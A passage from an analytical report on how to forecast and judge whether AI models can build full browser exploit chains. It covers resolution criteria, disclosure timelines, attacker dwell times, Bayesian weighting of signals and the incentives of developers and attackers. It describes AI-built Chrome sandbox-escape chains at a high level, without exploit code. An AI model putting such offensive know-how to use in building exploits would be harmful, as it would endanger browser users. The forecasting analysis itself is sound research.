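4. Human input: People may set the goal, provide source code, general tools and internet access, restart a crashed run and report that a target broke these rules. They may not choose bugs, suggest approaches, comment on failed attempts or write any of the exploit. The scaffold may not contain exploit code or advice specific to Chrome or Windows.
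5. Evidence: The developer must publish a hash of its complete logs by 31 December 2027. It must then give the judges the exploit, the exact versions and the logs of every run against this target, including failures and all human messages. The judges must reproduce the attack on a clean machine at least once in ten attempts, and Google must confirm the bugs.
6. Judge: Three exploit developers, named before the question opens, decide by majority and publish their reasons. None may have a financial interest in the company that made the model. Press reports and company announcements are not evidence on their own.
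7. Deadline: The attack must first succeed between 1 January and 31 December 2027. If the judges have not confirmed a chain by 30 June 2028, the question resolves no.

Because the question names one product, a chain against Firefox or an iPhone would not count. That is a real drawback, but if the question said "a major browser or similar system", people would argue over every claim. A platform can ask the same question separately about other targets. The goal also needs to be specific. Calif's Chrome chain is full only if reaching the GPU process counts as the end, which it does not under this question.

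The version clause prevents a developer from keeping an old copy of Chrome until Google's fixes reveal where the bugs are. The clause on defences rules out a weakened build like the first one in the Astra test. The question would allow OpenAI's request for a second attempt, since it corrected the target without giving the model an idea for the attack.

The limits on human input apply to what people contribute, not how long they spend, because of cases like Calif's four-word hint. The rule about scaffolds is needed to stop people from putting such a hint in the instructions before the run starts.

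Only the judges need the exploit and the logs, so a developer can prove its claim without giving attackers a working exploit. The hash makes it harder to rewrite the logs after seeing the judges' objections. Requiring one success in ten is deliberately lenient, because the question is whether AI can build such a chain at all, and even an unreliable exploit would show that it can.

The gap between the two deadlines leaves time for disclosure. A developer that reports its bugs on the last day of 2027 could wait 90 days for a fix and another 45 for users to install it. That wait would end on 14 May 2028, leaving the judges more than six weeks.

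If a question on whether judges will confirm an AI-built exploit chain resolves no, the judges may have rejected a chain, or nobody may have submitted one. A second question, on whether anyone will submit a chain, would help separate these explanations. If forecasters give submission a 30% chance and confirmation 12%, they put the chance that the judges would confirm a submitted chain at 40% (0.12 ÷ 0.30). A no on both questions would be very weak evidence that AI can't build such a chain.

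### Two borderline cases

Kumari describes two chains from Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 that could cause disputes if the question were worded more loosely. In one, the model found several unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read any file on a person's computer when they visited a web page. If the model had done this to Chrome in 2027, the question would still resolve to no, because the exploit read files but did not start a program.

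That may seem harsh, since many attackers want to steal files. If the goal had been to read a secret file, the judges would have had to examine the researchers' part in the session and, with particular care, the defences, because flaws in the JavaScript engine alone should not expose a user's files if the browser's process sandbox is working.

In the other case, a smaller model called GLM-5.3-Flash received public information about a recent Chrome flaw and another known flaw, and chained them into an exploit. The run took eight hours, cost $20.40, and needed 20 minutes of human attention. This case also resolves as "no", because both flaws were already public. If people chose the flaws for the model, it would also fail the clause on human input. Had the question defined "autonomous" as less than an hour of human work, the run would have met that definition regardless of what people did in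 those 20 minutes.

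## Weighing early, late and hidden signals together

As of November 2026, nobody seems to have publicly attributed to AI an exploit chain used in real attacks on browsers or phones. This is only weak evidence that attackers have no such chain, because signs of a quiet attack usually appear last and are easiest to hide. Laboratory evidence appears much sooner. In October, the security firm XBOW and Anthropic each described a full exploit chain that AI had helped build against Google Chrome.

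### From the same day to the following year

The earliest signal can come on the day a model is announced. Carlini and colleagues published their exploit results the same day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Developers can publish this quickly because they test a model before announcing it and can describe a result without revealing the bugs.

Disclosure embargoes delay demonstrations that outsiders can check, because they keep the details private while the vendor fixes the bugs. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026) describes a chain of three zero-days that XBOW built using agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. When a user loaded a web page, the chain ran code on their Windows computer, outside both of Chrome's sandboxes. XBOW finished the chain on 7 August, Google released fixes on 25 August and 3 September, and the article appeared on 14 October, 68 days after XBOW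 finished.

Google confirmed the bugs and paid XBOW $250,000, its top reward for a full Chrome exploit. This chain is therefore better evidence that AI-assisted exploit chains exist than Anthropic's April announcement, which didn't name the browser. It doesn't show that AI can build one autonomously, because researchers chose the targets, supplied context, challenged the results and decided which pieces to join. The agents searched the source code, tested ideas and drafted the exploit.

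The headline figure of six days covers only the last stage of the work. XBOW set itself the challenge in January, and its first full Chrome chain took two months. Dating this ability to October is therefore at least two months too late.

Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) followed on 27 October and described five attack chains from an unreleased model. The Chrome chain used four flaws to get from a web page to running code outside the sandbox on a stock Mac. Another chain gave an attacker root on some Linux servers over the network. The Windows exploit could only crash a server.

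The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws* (2026) points out that Anthropic reports "little human involvement" but doesn't say what people did at each step. It also lists the fix dates, from April for Windows to 20 October for Chrome. The public record of the Windows flaw names no finder, so for about six months nobody counting bugs credited to AI could have included it.

Mynavi News' *Anthropicの未公開AI、複数の脆弱性を組み合わせた攻撃コードを開発* (2026) attributes the timing to Anthropic's 90-plus-45-day disclosure policy. The policy can't explain all of it, because the listed Linux and Chrome fixes came out 12 and 7 days before the post rather than 45, although developers may have fixed some of the flaws earlier.

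Contests produce evidence only when they are held. A team that finished a chain on 9 October, the day after Pwn2Own Ireland ended, would have to wait until early 2027 for the next Pwn2Own. Meanwhile the vendor might fix one of the chain's bugs, as Mozilla did with the Firefox chain that was never demonstrated in Berlin. XBOW nearly had the same problem because Google already knew about a bug that one version of XBOW's chain relied on, but XBOW had replacement parts ready and swapped one in.

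Reports on real attacks follow their publishers' schedules. Google covered the August attacks on PaperCut in its quarterly report of 16 November. Its annual count of exploited zero-days is slower, and an attack from January 2025 did not appear in it until March 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group also notes that every zero-day in that count had a patch available, so the count left out any that vendors had not fixed. Statistics can come out faster. The group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) appeared on 30 September with data up to August.

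### How long attackers stay unnoticed

None of these publishers can report an attack that nobody has noticed. Kutscher reports that the median dwell time, from break-in to discovery, was 14 days for the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. For espionage and for North Korean IT workers hired under false identities, the median was 122 days. Mandiant attributes most of the overall rise to these two categories.

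The 122-day figure is the better guide to browser and phone chains, which are expensive to build and most useful to someone who wants to stay hidden. Even that figure is probably too low, because it leaves out undiscovered intrusions.

Late discovery can also make attribution impossible. Kutscher reports that intruders using BRICKSTORM, a program that gives them continued access to a network, stayed for nearly 400 days, while organisations typically keep logs for 90. By the time someone discovers such an intruder, the logs from roughly the first 300 days are gone, including any record of the break-in. That record would also be gone in at least half of the espionage cases if the victims kept logs for only 90 days. Investigators may then never learn which exploit the attackers used, let alone whether AI built it.

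Operation Triangulation, a campaign against iPhones, shows how long an exploit chain built by people can stay hidden. The attackers combined four zero-days and had probably been active since 2019, according to The Hacker News (2023). The Russian security company Kaspersky discovered the campaign in early 2023, after becoming a target itself. *Operation Triangulation* (Paganini, 2023) reports that Kaspersky noticed it while monitoring its own Wi-Fi network for mobile devices, a kind of monitoring few phone owners have.

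Kaspersky announced the campaign in June 2023 but, according to 9to5Mac's *‘Most sophisticated’ iPhone attack chain ‘ever seen’ used four 0-days*, withheld full details of the exploits until a conference talk that December. The attackers may not have used the same four flaws throughout, but the campaign stayed out of public view for more than three years. If attackers first used an AI-built chain in August 2026 and it stayed hidden as long, it would become public in about 2030.

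In March 2026, almost three years after Triangulation was exposed, Kaspersky (2026) published its conclusion, based on the code, that a collection of exploits called Coruna was an updated version of the Triangulation framework. It is confident that the same author wrote the kernel exploits in both. Two of Coruna's kernel exploits date from after Triangulation's exposure, so the author had kept working.

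### How far one signal should move a belief

A likelihood ratio is how much more probable a signal is if a claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives the new odds:

odds after = odds before × P(signal if true) ÷ P(signal if false)

The next two cases use illustrative numbers. Both start from a 50% probability that attackers use full exploit chains built by AI.

In the first case, a news article reports that hackers used AI in a sophisticated attack. Suppose the chance of seeing such an article is 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false, since journalists write about AI and hacking either way. The ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5, so even odds become 1.5 to 1, and the probability that the claim is true rises from 50% to 60%.

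In the second case, a browser maker publishes an analysis of a chain it caught in a real attack, with logs showing that a model built it. Suppose the chance of such an analysis is 0.5 if the claim is true and 0.01 if it is false. The ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.01 = 50, so the odds become 50 to 1 and belief rises to 98%.

Even if the claim is true, the browser maker's report is less likely to appear than the article. But the report is far more informative, because it would almost never appear if the claim were false. An announcement is therefore best judged by how easily it could have appeared without AI building a chain.

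The starting belief matters too. Someone who began at 10% would reach only 14% after the article, but 85% after the browser maker's report.

The same event can also have very different likelihood ratios for different claims. Google is very unlikely to have paid its top reward if XBOW had no working chain, so the payment is strong evidence that the chain exists. For the claim that the agents can build such a chain alone, the ratio is close to 1, because XBOW's researchers could have directed them to the same result whether or not they had that ability.

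### What silence is worth

The absence of a signal is evidence too, but only if the signal would probably have appeared by now. Suppose attackers have used ten AI-built chains. Investigators detect 30% of such chains and correctly attribute 20% of the ones they detect. These numbers are also illustrative. Each chain then has a 0.30 × 0.20 = 6% chance of public attribution, and the chance that none of the ten is ever attributed is

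(1 − 0.06)^10 ≈ 0.54

or 54%. Ten real cases would more likely than not leave no public trace of AI's role. If the alternative is that attackers have used no such chains, and false attributions never happen, silence should lower a 50% belief only to 35%. Attackers would have to use 49 chains before the chance of at least one attribution reached 95%.

The calculation assumes that each chain is detected or missed independently. If one careful group used all ten, investigators might find all of them or none, and the chance of finding none could be as high as 94%.

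Silence is even less informative soon after an attack. If investigators find only half of the detectable chains within 122 days, they will have found 15% of all chains by then instead of 30%, and the chance of silence will be 0.97^10, or about 74%.

If investigators improved enough to detect 60% of the chains and correctly attribute half of those, there would be only a 3% chance that ten chains produced no public case. Another year without one would then be good evidence that attackers were not using such chains.

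Loud attacks, by contrast, are hard to miss. The PaperCut attacker hit hundreds of systems within days, and GreyNoise was already watching the server. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that even successful automated attacks are noisy, but Help Net Security notes that Google expects the tools to become stealthier. A fall in detected AI attacks could therefore mean that attackers are using AI less or that they are hiding it better.

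Some known cases also involved mistakes. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that errors in the zero-day exploit that Google linked to AI in May probably interfered with its use. A group that makes fewer mistakes is less likely to appear in any report.

### One model release, many signals

We can multiply likelihood ratios only if the signals are independent once we know whether the claim is true. Five independent signals with a ratio of 1.5 each would give a combined ratio of about 7.6 and raise a 50% belief to 88%. If the five are one signal repeated, the belief should rise only to 60%.

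The release of GPT-5.6 Sol prompted several demonstrations. Searchlight Cyber's *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (2026) describes how a researcher tried the model's Ultra version soon after its release and found a way to run code on servers running WordPress, the website software. Hacktron tested the same version on Chrome, and Pedhapati's *Watching GPT-5.6 Write a Chrome Exploit* reports that the model built a complete renderer exploit with "limited nudges". XBOW's chain came from the same family of models.

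Together, these three results show that success did not depend on one team's skill, because different teams succeeded against different targets. But they are mostly evidence about one model, so treating them as three separate signs that AI in general has improved would count the same improvement three times.

The WordPress case also shows that a reproduction can add less evidence than it seems to. Searchlight Cyber delayed publication over a weekend so that website owners could update. Meanwhile, Calif and Hacktron independently reproduced the full chain. Their work is good evidence that the exploit works, but weaker evidence that other teams would have found the flaws unprompted, because the update may have shown them where to look.

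Better models can also produce a surge of reports in many places at once. InfoQ (2026) quotes Linux kernel maintainer Willy Tarreau as saying that reports to the kernel's security list rose from 2–3 a week to 5–10 a day, and that most are now correct. His colleague Greg Kroah-Hartman says every open-source security team is seeing the same thing. If ten projects and a hacking contest all announce a surge in the same spring, the same few models may have caused all of them.

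Press coverage also makes one finding look like several. Help Net Security, TechRadar, Otto and Information Age all based their accounts of the exploit_agent case on the same Google report. Mynavi News describes Anthropic's October chains and relies on The Hacker News to check whether Google had fixed the Android flaw. A reader should trace each article to whoever did the work and count that source once.

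### Who gains from hiding a signal, and who from exaggerating

States have the most to gain from hiding an exploit chain. A spy agency loses access to its targets once the vendor learns of the bugs and fixes them, and it gains nothing from telling the public that AI helped. Craig Costello, the computer scientist who spoke to Information Age, thinks states still have an edge in long, targeted operations. If he is right, the attackers most able to use an AI-built browser chain are also among the least likely to reveal it.

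Exploit sellers need secrecy because a published exploit soon loses its value. According to the title of Searchlight Cyber's post, brokers pay $500,000 for the kind of WordPress exploit that its researcher found with $25 of AI use. He published it, but someone who sold it instead would have left no public sign of what the model could do. Criminal attackers also gain from hiding their methods, since a victim who knows how they got in can shut them out.

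Keeping an exploit chain secret has become riskier, however. As more people use AI to look for bugs, someone else is more likely to find and report the ones the chain relies on. This should push some owners to use or sell their chains sooner, which would make those chains easier to detect.

Developers gain from overstating what their models can do. According to Mynavi News, Anthropic ended its October post by arguing that anyone can now develop similar exploits without human intervention, and that defenders therefore need powerful models too. It then recommended a programme that gives security professionals access to Anthropic's models. But an unreleased model built the five chains, so they don't show what anyone else could do with a public model.

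Security vendors have similar incentives, since a dramatic exploit advertises the firm that built it. Hacktron doesn't sell GPT-5.6, but its website announces a partnership with OpenAI to find vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems, which is a reason to check its praise for the model but not to dismiss it. Attackers who want a reputation can exaggerate too, and the broken exploits for PHP show how easy this is.

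A statement deserves more weight when it goes against the speaker's interests. XBOW's admission that its six-day chain followed months of work is easy to believe because it makes the achievement less dramatic. Google had little reason to exaggerate a successful attack on its own browser, especially one built with a competitor's model, so its payment is more convincing than XBOW's announcement.

### The signals compared

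The table lists the signals roughly in the order they arrive. The times are estimates based on the 2026 cases, and the last row also draws on Triangulation.

| Signal | Usual arrival | Ease of hiding | Main misreading | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's first announcement | Same day as the model | Easy; the developer decides what to publish | Treating one success as typical | Existence; autonomy if full logs follow |
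| Benchmark score | Same day to about two months after the model | Easy for an unreleased model, hard for a public one | Treating one stage as a whole chain | Reliability, for one link |
| Surge in bug reports | Weeks after better models appear | Hard; many projects receive the reports | Treating found bugs as working exploits | None directly |
| Demonstration with details | One to six months after the work | Easy; the finder can sell the exploit instead | Counting only the final days of work | Existence; autonomy if full logs follow |
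| Contest win | At the next contest, up to about five months away | Easy before registration, hard on stage | Assuming that a team that used AI let it build the chain | Existence, if the team documents AI's part |
| Report on a loud attack | Days to about three months | Hard; sensors and victims notice | Treating flaws in a server as equal to a browser chain | Use |
| AI provider's account records | Months to more than a year after the activity | Easy; attackers can run open models themselves | Treating requests for help as successful attacks | Use |
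| Time to exploit and zero-day counts | One to 14 months after the attack | Easy for quiet attacks, which the figures miss | Crediting AI with every change | Use, weakly |
| Exploit prices | Over several contests or years | Easy; private sales are secret | Treating a smaller budget as a cheaper exploit | None directly |
| Forecast question | At its deadline, or earlier if it resolves yes | Depends on the proof it requires | Treating "no" as proof that nothing happened | Whichever claim its criteria describe |
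| Attribution of a quiet attack | Months to years, or never | Very easy | Treating silence as absence | Use |
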